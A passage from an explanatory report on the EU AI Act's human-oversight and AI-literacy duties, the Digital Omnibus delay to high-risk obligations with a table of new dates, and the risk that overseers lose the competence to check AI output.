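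The European Union does not require any of these designs. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates high-risk systems, which include many used for credit, employment and education. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues list the abilities this covers, such as monitoring for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), interpreting the output and overriding it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

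Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how people should maintain that competence when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they can still do the work when the AI is unavailable. The Act has no equivalent of the reactor operators' quarterly shifts.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The bank's duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, which include both articles. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, from another law firm, gives these dates:

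| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the first date. According to Cooley, if a type of system is lawfully on the market before its deadline, the new duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Most of the high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to AI built into machinery, which has its own regulation.

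One duty about staff knowledge already applies. From February 2025, Article 4 required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union softened this in July 2026, and organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A short course on how AI systems work and where they go wrong might well be enough to comply, but the loan reviewer could complete it and still not notice that the system had counted a bonus as salary.
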